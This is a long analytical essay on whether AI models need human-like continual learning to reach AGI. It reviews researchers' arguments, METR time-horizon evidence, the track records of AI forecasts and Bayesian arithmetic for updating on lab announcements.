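Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, asks when anyone would choose an agent over an employee or an intern. In the passage from *AGI is still a decade away* quoted by Willison, he gives the lack of continual learning as one of several reasons people couldn't do so yet. Others include too little intelligence and weak computer use. The interview is from October 2025, and computer use in particular has improved since.

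In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, complains that a model has no very good way to update its beliefs and knowledge after it fails. He wouldn't call a system AGI unless it could work through difficulties and get unstuck. GPT-6 Astra tested and revised its own ideas about the rules while playing ARC-AGI-3, which is some evidence that newer models can do this in simple settings and within a session.

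| Critic | What current models lack | Could a model with fixed weights have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Generalisation as good as a person's | Possibly at release, but his learner would go on growing |
| Sutton | Constant adjustment to new experience | No, in his view |
| LeCun | A world model it can plan with | Yes for the planning, no for learning from its actions |
| Karpathy | Several abilities, including memory | Most of them, and memory too if notes are good enough |
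| Tworek | Recovery from failure | Within a session, yes |

Four of the five also have a commercial interest in the answer. Sutskever, Sutton, LeCun and Tworek all run or co-founded companies that are looking for something better. Tworek's new laboratory is developing learning algorithms that go beyond current training, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. Amodei has the opposite interest, since Anthropic sells frozen models.

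### The case that broad training is enough

Amodei's main argument is that training on enough different things produces abilities nobody trained for. GPT-2, trained on a wide range of web pages, generalised much better than GPT-1, which was trained on a narrow body of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. Amodei remembers giving a model a list of house sizes and prices, and it continued the pattern, which amounts to a rough linear regression. He told Patel that reinforcement learning is now broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

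Amodei also thinks in-context learning covers part of what people learn at work, though he calls it a little weaker and more short-term. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person around 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Amodei puts the reading time at days or weeks. Months of work would need a context perhaps ten times as long, which would take a lot of memory. He considers this an engineering problem, not a research one, but admits he no longer follows the details.

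Amodei's best example is programming. He said customers rarely complain that Claude doesn't know their codebase or hasn't worked at the company for a year. Patel objected that programmers are unusual because the codebase serves as an external memory. Amodei replied that this supports his view, since the model learns from reading what a new employee might take six months to learn. Reading can replace experience where people have written the experience down, but we can learn little from programming about jobs where they haven't.

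Patel also brought up a 2025 METR experiment that used AI tools from early that year. Experienced programmers working on projects they knew well took about a fifth longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Amodei said the benefit was unmistakable inside Anthropic. But although he had every reason to give a larger figure, he put the overall speed-up from coding models at only 15 to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months before.

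Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, argued in August 2025 that continual learning isn't a bottleneck for the present approach. He expects models with more context and computing to behave as if they learned on the job, though by a different method than people use. The resemblance is only partial so far, as the best systems on Continual Learning Bench gained only about a quarter of the improvement available to them.

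Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, is also less sceptical than Patel. He replied to the June 2025 essay in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* and has since made a more specific claim. If someone gave Claude Opus 4.6 and its coding software as much attention over six months as a new video editor receives, he would bet on it doing most of the editor's tasks with the help of copious notes. This would be an excellent experiment, but no published trial has come to light. Mowshowitz also asks what would happen to the lessons a model had learned during use when its developer replaced it two months later.

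Frequently replacing models with newer ones can partly substitute for learning. In June 2025 Patel rated the models five out of ten on simple language tasks, such as picking clips from a transcript. In February 2026 he said they did maybe a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips. No model had learned his taste in the meantime, but newer frozen models were better at the task. These are one user's casual ratings, and his complaint still partly holds because he had no way to coach a model from a seven to a nine.

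Copies provide another substitute, because whatever one release has learned is available in every copy of it. A reader's comment on Patel's December essay takes this further and treats all the copies together as the learner. They could find out from customers which skill was missing, build practice environments for it and train the next version. The commenter supposes that the group needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person but has tens of thousands of copies collecting it. Suppose a person needs 125 working days to become good at a job, and there are 10,000 copies:

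125 days × 1,000 ÷ 10,000 copies = 12.5 days

The group would then learn the job ten times faster than a person. But if it needed a million times as much experience as a person, the highest ratio discussed earlier, it would take 12,500 working days, or about 50 years. The calculation also assumes that all the copies can do the same job at once, which works for customer support but not for learning one host's taste in video. The commenter gives winning a war as another exception, because a thousand copies can't each be sent to a different war.

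### What the measurements leave out

METR's time horizon is the best-known evidence that newer frozen models are better at long tasks. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and tests a model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the time people took. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the predicted success rate is 50%. METR put this horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026. The horizon therefore grew at least 270-fold, or about eight doublings, in three years. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

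None of these models changed its weights while METR was testing it. The result is therefore strong evidence against the view that long, complicated work requires models to update their weights during use. It also supports the idea that new releases can substitute for learning, because the whole rise came from replacing one frozen model with another.

But the tasks are self-contained, so the measure mostly leaves out the local knowledge that Patel's argument is about. The people METR timed were usually skilled newcomers to the task. If insiders work 5 to 18 times faster, a task that takes a newcomer 16 hours would take an insider between about 50 minutes and just over three hours. This conversion is crude, because the ratio comes from a few issues in one organisation's code, but it suggests that the horizon might be much shorter if measured against a company's own staff. The horizon also doesn't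 measure improvement with experience, so a model with a 16-hour horizon may be no better at a job on its hundredth day than on its first. Finally, the horizon is based on a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept.

OpenAI's own research offers evidence against this view. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that same month that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

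The agents may lack what a colleague would have picked up by now, but we can't tell from the figure why people stepped in. They may have supplied missing local knowledge, corrected a bad judgement, or just approved a large computing job. A sentence of advice might count the same as an hour of help. The figure also covers only successful tasks, so it omits those where help wasn't enough. Human interns need supervision too, so the useful comparison is how quickly that need declines. If a researcher had to give the same correction in March and again in September, that would be good evidence for Patel's view. OpenAI probably has the records to check this.

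### Why train so many skills in advance?

Patel argues in a December essay that it is pointless to spend heavily on teaching models to use Excel and web browsers if they will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't near if they won't. People don't practice every program they might use in advance, so the spending suggests that the labs don't expect a human-like learner soon.

The most interesting reply is that this training may produce the learner. Amodei says the aim is to generalise, not to cover every skill, just as pretraining never covered every possible sentence. On this view, a model that has practised with a thousand unfamiliar tools gets better at picking up the next one. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* similarly suggested that varied practice could do for acting in the world what pretraining did for common sense. The result would be an agent that can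 enter a new situation, take notes and work things out.

This reply escapes the dilemma, but it needs evidence. A laboratory could exclude one field from training, then check whether models trained on more and more of the other fields need fewer examples to learn it. If they did, that would support Amodei. If they started at a higher level but needed just as many examples to improve, they would have gained knowledge without becoming better learners. Patel calls the question open. The public evidence from ARC-AGI-3 somewhat favours generalisation, although those games have clear rules and outsiders don't know what OpenAI trained Astra on.

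Another explanation for the spending is that a laboratory has to earn money this year, whatever it expects in three years. If a set of practice tasks for financial models costs $1 million and brings in $3 million over eighteen months, it is worth buying even if a better learner then makes it obsolete. Patel accepts that teaching common tools once is more efficient than having every copy learn them separately, but thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to the company. Even if he is right, laboratories would probably buy this training whether or not they expected a better learner soon, so the purchases are weak evidence of what they expect.

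Others defend the spending as a way to build an automated AI researcher, which would then discover how to make a human-like learner. Patel finds this very implausible, because a system without a child's ability to learn would have to solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He also points out, fairly, that such a researcher wouldn't need to make PowerPoint slides. But his first objection is weaker than it sounds. A system might find a learning algorithm that it doesn't itself run on, just as engineers can design aircraft without being able to fly. It would need to plan experiments and build on the results, but a research group can keep much of that information in files.

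### Three questions that people treat as one

Human-like learning could be necessary for AGI by definition, for large economic effects, or for automating AI research, and the evidence differs for each.

Whether general intelligence requires human-like learning depends on the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues require lasting memory, so a system that retains nothing can't be AGI in their sense, however much work it does. OpenAI's charter mentions only the work a system can do. Patel's standard is automating 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and one would have to examine those jobs to find out whether they require learning. Sutskever pointed out in his interview with Patel that if AGI means a finished mind that already knows how to do every job, then humans don't qualify, because they lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning it as they go.

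There is already fairly strong evidence that AI can have large economic effects without human-like learning. In December 2025, Patel wrote that AI labs' revenue was four orders of magnitude below what AGI would earn, since knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. That overstated the gap. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026, by Amodei's account, and OpenAI's finance chief said her company's had passed $20 billion in 2025. If wages are $30 trillion, they were about 1,000 times the two companies' combined revenue. By August 2026, Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year, and The Business Times put OpenAI's at over $40 billion, which reduced the ratio to under 300. Nearly all of that revenue came from models that don't learn from their users after release.

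Revenue doesn't measure how many workers AI replaces, and the trillions that Amodei expects are still a forecast. Patel's estimate that AI would displace "less than a quarter" of white-collar employment if progress stalled is more revealing. He offered this as a modest figure, but the loss of even a tenth would be a very large economic event. He and Amodei disagree more about whether frozen models can take over entire jobs than about whether they can matter a great deal.

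AI research looks better suited to automation than most professions because its results are numerical, the work happens on computers, and an agent can repeat a small experiment thousands of times. Greenblatt expects full automation of AI research before models match the best people at learning on the job. He estimates that a brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while the largest training runs would soon reach 10²⁷, or about 3,300 lifetimes' worth. If developers could match human learning with a brain's worth of computing, a training run of that size would already produce something vastly superhuman. He therefore infers that efficient learning will either come later or need much more computing than a brain uses.

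Some parts of AI research allow much less trial and error. Nobody can repeat a leading laboratory's largest training run a thousand times, and learning to judge which ideas deserve such a run may take years. Javed argues that real shifts in a field come from people who build new concepts out of their own experience, an ability he thinks current systems lack entirely. The OpenAI result doesn't settle whether he is right, because people still set the research priorities there.

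Automating AI research would also not by itself give a system the rest of human expertise, because even a very efficient learner needs experience to learn from. If a system can become good at running hospitals only by helping to run them, automated research could quickly produce a system able to learn the job, but it would still have to wait for hospitals to let it take part.

### Observations that would favour each side

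Several results would make the case for human-like learning stronger:

- The need for human help stops falling as new models come out, and most of what remains consists of corrections that people have made before.
- Models keep improving on self-contained tests, while firms outside software still can't hand over whole jobs after a year of trying.
- A company lets one version of a model learn in its weights from each customer and gives another version only notes. The learning version does clearly better after six months, with the same base model and the same amount of feedback.

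Other results would favour Amodei, Lambert and Mowshowitz:

- A frozen model with notes matches a human employee of six months' standing in a job that leaves few written records, such as Patel's video editing.
- Broader training steadily reduces the number of examples a model needs in a field its developer had left out.
- Agents complete week-long research projects, including the choice of what to try next, and people rarely have to step in.

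If Anthropic or OpenAI released a model with weight-level learning next year, that would be very weak evidence that general intelligence requires it, because a company may add a feature merely because it is useful or cheaper than a long context. Amodei says Anthropic is working on continual learning even though he thinks models can get most of the way to general intelligence without it. A higher score from a new frozen model on a familiar benchmark would also do little to settle the question, since Patel too expects those scores to keep rising.

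## How earlier promises and earlier doubts turned out

People on both sides of the argument about human-like learning have been forecasting AI for years, and the deadlines for many of their forecasts have passed. Their records can help a reader decide how seriously to take new forecasts. But these records can easily be misleading, because people tend to remember the spectacular failures.

### How to build a record

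An assessor should first choose a source and a period, such as one executive's statements between 2020 and 2025 about when AI advances would arrive, and then record every forecast from that period. Looking up only famous mistakes would leave out the forecasts that came true. Each entry needs the date, the original words and a rule for what counts as success, and the assessor should write the rule before checking what happened. If the speaker later moves the deadline, the first forecast stays in the record as a miss and the new one becomes a separate entry.

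Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, graded twelve forecasts about that year. One was right, one was partly right, and the other ten failed or mostly failed. Nine of those ten overestimated AI. The tenth was Taylor's own guess from 2023 that models would still fail at certain easy word puzzles. But Taylor calls the list a convenience sample and points out that people who make striking forecasts about the near future are more likely to expect rapid progress. The list therefore probably leaves out many people who expected an uneventful 2025.

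A forum user predicted that a small model that constantly updated its own weights would reach GPT-4's level within six months. Taylor marked this false before the forecaster's deadline of 1 February 2026. No such model is known to have appeared by then, so the verdict was probably right, but an assessor should wait until the deadline has passed.

Some sources publish their own records. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, made 69 forecasts between 2018 and 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% counting only full hits, or 57% with half credit for partial ones. The report grades itself, so a sceptical reader should check a few verdicts. The rate also depends on how hard the forecasts were, because easy ones, such as predicting that next year's models will beat this year's, would raise it.

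When a forecaster gives a probability, the Brier score takes confidence into account:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

A forecast can be scored by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, during 2025. None did, so he scores 0.36. Someone who had said 50% would score 0.25, and someone who had said 100% would score 1.

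### The perceptron and Herbert Simon

Promises of machines that learn for themselves are almost as old as AI. In July 1958 the New York Times reported on the perceptron, an early neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, under the headline "New Navy Device Learns By Doing". Transformer quotes the report's best-known line, that the machine would one day "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The newspaper attributed that expectation to the US Navy, which funded the work, but people who repeat the line often leave this out. In the demonstration, a computer learned after about fifty attempts to tell whether a square was marked on the left or the right.

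Only one of the promises in the report had a date. The Navy expected to spend about a year and $100,000 building a perceptron that could read and write. The machine that Rosenblatt's team finished around 1960 could learn to recognise simple shapes and letters but couldn't read or write, so this promise was a miss. The report also said that later perceptrons would recognise people and instantly translate speech. Neural networks now do both, over half a century later, but an assessor can't score that promise as a hit or a miss because it had no deadline.

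Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. This forecast had a date and a plain standard, and by 1985 it had clearly failed. In 1957, Simon and Allen Newell had made a forecast that turned out to be partly right. They said that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. They were right about what computers could eventually do, but it took four times as long as they predicted, and anyone planning around the forecast would have cared mostly about the date.

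### Armstrong and Sotala's study

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those 95 put it between 15 and 25 years after the forecast. They also reported that experts' dates looked much like non-experts' dates, and that both resembled the dates in forecasts that had already failed.

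The finding about experts, which people still cite as a reason to ignore them, rests on a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, pointed out that the public dataset didn't divide people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, and they acknowledged the error. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, people who worked specifically on AGI tended to expect it sooner than other AI researchers did. That might be because they know more, or because people who expect AGI soon choose to work on it.

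The correction doesn't affect the clustering of dates. A cynical explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to attract interest and far enough away that nobody will check. But an honest forecaster could also give the same answer every decade. Suppose someone believes that the necessary breakthrough has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after twenty years is

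0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.50

so this person's median forecast is "in twenty years", whether we ask in 1960, 1980 or 2000. A date that keeps receding therefore doesn't prove that the forecaster is careless, though it does suggest that they have seen little sign of progress.

### Musk and Amodei

This defence doesn't work for Elon Musk. In 2024 he said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", which Taylor marks as mostly false. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as smarter than any human at anything, might come that year and if not, "next year for sure". Someone who thinks the chance is modest and the same every year has no reason to say "for sure". That forecast runs until the end of 2026, but people still have to help OpenAI's agents with research tasks that take a few hours, so a second miss looks almost certain.

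Whether Dario Amodei's best-known miss counts as one depends more on the wording. In March 2025 he said that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". Taylor took September as the deadline and marked the forecast false "in the relevant sense", since the number of lines is a poor measure of who is programming. In October Amodei said the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. He hadn't originally said whose code he meant, so the forecast may have come true on a narrow reading, but most listeners would have thought he meant programming in general.

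The forecast also changed as others repeated it. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) attributes to Amodei a prediction that AI would write 90% of all software code by the end of 2025. This version has a deadline three months later but makes a much broader claim. He was too early under either version, although he was right to expect rapid change. Sholto Douglas, his colleague at Anthropic, has said that engineers wrote most of their code by hand at the start of 2025 and barely any by the end.

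### Did 2026 bring a solution to continual learning?

Douglas's prediction for 2026 is the most relevant forecast for claims about human-like learning. gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026), a blog post, attributes it to the No Priors podcast and quotes him as saying "Continual learning [will get] solved in a satisfying way in 2026". The brackets mark a changed verb, and Transformer has "gets solved" instead. Neither version explains what "satisfying" means or whether a solution that stayed inside a laboratory would count.

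The blog also reports that Google DeepMind researchers expected a solution in 2026. It suggests that two rival laboratories might have seen something outsiders hadn't, but its example, Google's Nested Learning, was already public.

Several companies released or announced something under the name of continual learning during the year. In January Datawizz (2026), which sells tools for building specialised language models, launched Continuous Learning, a product that turns customers' edits, complaints and reopened support tickets into training data and tests each retrained model before release. The company says that "continuous" is "configurable, not always-on". In February Baseten (2026), which runs AI models for businesses, called continual learning for narrow tasks "essentially solved". It argues that remembering gets harder as the range of things a model has to remember grows, so a model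 that only summarises documents is much easier to update than a general assistant. That is plausible, but Baseten has an interest in saying so, and Douglas's prediction was presumably about more than narrow tasks.

Google's sleep method, which it publicised in October, updates weights but is still research. Noeri's system, announced in November, will mostly change the software around its models. In early December Zvi Mowshowitz called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, though he was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have said that either model updates its weights from conversations with users.

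On a strict reading, Douglas's prediction comes true only if a general model on sale by 31 December 2026 learns from ordinary use by updating its weights, retains what it learns for months and doesn't get worse at other things. Nothing known by early December comes close, so on this reading the prediction will fail unless a laboratory unexpectedly releases such a model in the last few weeks of the year.

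On a loose reading, a product would qualify if a user could correct it once and it did better in later sessions, wherever it stored the correction. The forum post *When Memories Get Good* expected saved notes to make this kind of continual learning "quite useful over 2026 and 2027". It reported that newer models were better at ignoring notes that didn't matter. Claude, for example, disregarded an irrelevant note about an apple, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 kept mentioning it. Half a point seems fair. Products do now remember preferences and corrections between sessions, but the modest gains on Continual Learning Bench suggest that they still learn little from experience, and few people would be satisfied with an employee like that.

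Another possibility, which can't be tested, is that a laboratory has solved the problem and kept quiet. In early January 2026 an anonymous account on X claimed that this had happened. The rumour spread to AI forums, where some readers took it seriously, partly because the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had reportedly linked to it. Others replied that the account was notorious for inventing things. One reader argued more convincingly that a laboratory with a full solution could charge over $10,000 a month for an AI remote worker, and so would be under great pressure to release it. A company might still hold it back for safety or secrecy, but almost a year later nobody has confirmed the rumour, and an assessor should give it very little weight.

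### Hassabis's changing dates

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and ran Google DeepMind until recently, brought his estimate for AGI forward considerably in 2026. It is easiest to see by how much if we convert each statement into calendar dates:

| When he said it | Estimate | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years | Late 2030 to late 2035 |
| January 2026 | 5 to 10 years | Early 2031 to early 2036 |
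| April 2026 | A "very good chance" within 5 years | By spring 2031 |
| May 2026 | About 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

The December estimate comes from Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes the January and May statements and treats them as if two different people had made them. The statements are closer than he implies, since both ranges include 2031, but the emphasis clearly shifted.

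Reports disagree about Hassabis's earlier estimate. The October Wall Street Journal profile, reproduced in Mint as *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, gives his estimate from earlier in 2026 as three to five years. That matches what he said in the spring but not in January. The Free Press Journal (2026) notes that other outlets give longer windows and calls the exact trajectory disputed. Compared with his January estimate, the early end of his range is now more than two years sooner and the late end more than six years sooner. If he gave the three-to-five-year estimate in May, the early end has moved by less than a year and the late end by less than two.

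In April, Hassabis said his estimate hadn't changed since 2010, when his co-founder Shane Legg predicted that AGI would take twenty years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. That would mean 2030, which was just outside the range Hassabis had given three months earlier.

It is more useful to ask what changed his mind. In January, Hassabis said that continual learning "has not been cracked yet" and that AGI probably needed one or two more big breakthroughs (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). In April he still listed continual learning as missing, along with long-term planning and better memory. Tom's Guide attributes part of his growing confidence to progress with AI agents, but no report of the October interview seems to mention a solution to continual learning. He may expect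 one soon, or he may now think that notes and long contexts will be enough.

A change in definition could also explain part of the shift. In January his standard included physical skill at the level of elite athletes, and he said robotics was still far from that level. The October profile describes AGI as having the full cognitive range of the human brain, which may or may not include physical skill.

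### The record of the doubters

Sceptics who said that models would never do a particular thing have often been wrong. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. By the following year, models trained mostly on text could answer questions about situations like this. His wider argument for world models may still be right.

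Mathematics is an even clearer case. When Epoch AI introduced its FrontierMath problems in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao guessed that AI would need at least several years to solve the hardest ones he had seen. Epoch later added an even harder set, Tier 4. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that set in September 2026, and that Epoch declared it saturated. Tao isn't a professional sceptic, and most experts would probably have agreed with him at the time.

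Forecasters have also been too cautious about some things. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, even though that expert expects the share of working hours that involve AI to rise from 2% to 18% by 2030. In Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026), a forecaster who now works at METR reviews the predictions about 2026 that she made in mid-January. Within weeks, those about software engineering already seemed much too conservative to her.

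Forecasters also commonly overestimate AI progress. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. The same people underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two, though. One forecaster predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but the best score at the end of 2025 was 37.2%.

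*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI automating coding and then becoming superintelligent during 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the most detailed attempt to grade a bold forecast, compares the scenario's numbers with what happened. It estimates that, overall, progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, so a year of the scenario's progress took about eighteen and a half months.

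That figure depends on several choices. The team averaged by category because seven of its fifteen predictions were about computing power. A simple average would have given 75%. METR's time horizon, measured here at an 80% success rate, was moving at 104% of the pace in one version of the forecast and 66% of the pace in another. The two versions differ because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. In July 2026 the team said the overall pace was more like 75%, but this was a new judgement about progress and matches the earlier simple average only by coincidence.

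The scenario did worst on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual rise, to 74.5%, was about a fifth of that. It did better on revenue. OpenAI slightly exceeded the forecast of $18 billion for 2025, and Anthropic has apparently already passed the $55 billion predicted for the leading company at the end of 2026.

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, but someone who expected progress to stall that year would have been much more wrong. This comparison tests only the opening of the scenario, and the predictions for 2025 were much less extraordinary than those for 2027. The team also graded its own work.

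Some doubts have held up well. Gary Marcus predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would complete more than four of the ten tasks he set with Miles Brundage, and Taylor judges this correct. Patel's June 2025 forecast that continual learning wouldn't be solved within the next few years has also held so far, although only a year and a half has passed. Doubters have done badly when they named a test that a frozen model could be trained to pass, but better when they doubted that models would learn lastingly from ordinary use, which leading developers haven't yet shown in public. Marcus also says that AGI won't arrive this decade, but nobody can score that prediction for several years.

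### What the speakers stand to gain

Nearly everyone with a prominent forecast has a reason to prefer one answer. A laboratory that expects AGI soon can more easily raise money to build it, and its staff often own shares. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. A start-up such as Integral AI can attract more attention by using the word "AGI" than by presenting a warehouse puzzle.

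Contracts can also give a company a reason to declare AGI early. Under terms that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel confirmed that OpenAI had achieved AGI. The panel was there to stop OpenAI from simply making the declaration itself. The companies may have renegotiated since.

Rival start-ups have the opposite incentive, because they need investors to believe that today's models have a serious flaw. Noeri complains about frozen models. It also claims, in a passage that Jack Clark of Anthropic quotes in his newsletter, that a small model directing other models and tools can beat leading models at a fraction of the cost. Rich Sutton's Oak Lab has a similar incentive. Independent critics need to keep their audiences, and Marcus's post about Hassabis includes a request to subscribe.

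People also promise imminent AGI for reasons other than money. Hassabis has acknowledged using some of his more urgent language to get governments and economists to take AGI seriously, according to Tom's Guide. He also said in January that nobody should turn AGI into a marketing term.

A motive for making a claim weakens it as evidence, because the speaker might have said the same thing even if it were false. If a chief executive would announce that AGI is three years away whatever the company's researchers had found, we learn nothing about their findings from the announcement. The claim could still be true. The people with the strongest interest in a forecast are often also those who have seen unreleased models, so ignoring them entirely would lose useful information. The best response is to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker, such as an outside test.

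Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Behrouz had an incentive to call Nested Learning a solution to continual learning, but he said he doubted it was one. Hassabis would have pleased investors in January by saying AGI was close, but he said current systems were nowhere near it. His October estimate is harder to interpret because it suits his employer, and he hasn't said publicly which of the missing abilities he now expects to arrive first.

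## How far an announcement should move a forecast

Suppose a laboratory announces that it has solved continual learning. A reader would want to know how likely the claim is to be true, and how much sooner AGI would arrive if it were. Both answers are guesses, but simple arithmetic keeps the guesses consistent and shows which matter most. The numbers in the examples below are invented unless they come from a named forecast.

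### Base rates, odds and the likelihood ratio

A forecast starts from a base rate, which here is how often comparable research programmes have a real breakthrough. In this example, a breakthrough is a method that lets a leading model keep learning from ordinary use by updating its weights, without losing earlier abilities. If one in ten comparable programmes has such a method, the reader's prior, meaning the probability before any news, is 10%.

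Odds are easier to update than probabilities. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a laboratory with a real breakthrough has a 60% chance of announcing one this year, and a laboratory without one has a 20% chance of announcing one anyway, the likelihood ratio is 3.

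new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio
1/9 × 3 = 1/3, which is a probability of 25%

The announcement makes the claim more likely, but the claim is still probably false. Suppose an unconnected group then repeats the work and gets the same result. If this would happen 50% of the time for a real breakthrough and 2.5% of the time for a false one, the likelihood ratio is 20.

1/3 × 20 = 20/3, which is a probability of 87%

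Counting cases gives the same answers. Out of 10,000 research programmes, 1,000 have a breakthrough and 600 of those announce it. Of the 9,000 without one, 1,800 announce one anyway, so 600 of the 2,400 announcements, or 25%, are real. Outsiders then replicate 300 of the real ones and 45 of the others, so 300 of the 345 replicated announcements, or 87%, are real.

If the 10% base rate came from checking how many past *announcements* had held up, it would already account for the announcement, and multiplying by 3 would count it twice. The ratio of 20 holds only if the second group would rarely replicate a false result. If the group reused the company's software and test questions, it might "replicate" a false result a quarter of the time. The ratio would then be 2, and the probability would rise only to 40%.

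### From a breakthrough to a date

Whether AGI requires this kind of learning is disputed, so the forecast has to allow for both answers. Let there be a 60% chance that it does. If it does, AGI by the end of 2030 has a probability of 40% with the breakthrough and 12% without it. (Without it, someone else might still find a method in time.) If AGI doesn't require such learning, the probability is 45%. With p as the probability that the breakthrough is real:

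forecast = 0.6 × [0.40 × p + 0.12 × (1 − p)] + 0.4 × 0.45

before the news: 0.6 × [0.040 + 0.108] + 0.18 = 0.269, or 27%
after the announcement: 0.6 × [0.100 + 0.090] + 0.18 = 0.294, or 29%
after the replication: 0.6 × [0.348 + 0.016] + 0.18 = 0.398, or 40%

The announcement more than doubles the probability of a breakthrough but moves the AGI forecast by only two or three percentage points. Even if the breakthrough were certain, the forecast would be no higher than 42%, because a system that learns well might still lack something else that AGI requires.

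People who disagree about the 60% should react differently to the same news:

| Chance that AGI requires such learning | Before the news | After the announcement | After the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 36% | 37% | 42% |
| 60% | 27% | 29% | 40% |
| 90% | 18% | 22% | 37% |

Someone who thinks lasting learning is essential starts with a lower forecast and should move it much further, by 19 points in total. Someone who thinks models can manage without it can reasonably leave their forecast almost unchanged after the announcement. If a sceptic who has always called continual learning the missing piece barely changes their forecast after a solution has been replicated, they need to revise either their numbers or their stated reasons.

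These calculations assume that the news changes neither the 60% nor the 45%, which may be wrong. A laboratory that can solve continual learning may be ahead in other ways too. If the reader also raised the 45% to 50% because of the replication, the last forecast would be 42% instead of 40%. Other kinds of news can change the 60%. If a frozen model with good notes matched an experienced employee, and the reader cut the 60% to 30%, the forecast would rise from 27% to 36% without any breakthrough. That is a much bigger change than the announcement made.

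### How the sum goes wrong

Press coverage makes it easy to count one piece of evidence many times. If a reader starts with a 10% probability of a breakthrough and multiplies the odds by 3 after reading about a press release, the probability rises to 25%. If ten outlets report the same release and the reader multiplies the odds by 3 for each, it rises to 99.98%. But the nine later reports would have appeared whether or not the claim was true, so each should multiply the odds by only about 1, which leaves the probability at about 25%. A later report adds evidence only if the journalist found something out, for instance by calling a researcher who had tried the method.

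Companies also choose which results to announce. Imagine a test that a worthless method passes 5% of the time by luck and a real one passes 60% of the time. One pass in one attempt has a ratio of 12 and would raise 10% to 57%. But if the laboratory tried twenty versions and announced the one that passed, the chance of at least one lucky pass is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

A real method would almost certainly pass at least once in twenty attempts, so the ratio falls to about 1.6 and the probability rises only to 15%. The same thing happens across an industry when twenty start-ups each try once and only the lucky one issues a press release. It therefore helps to know how many versions a company tried, and whether it promised, before knowing the result, to publish it.

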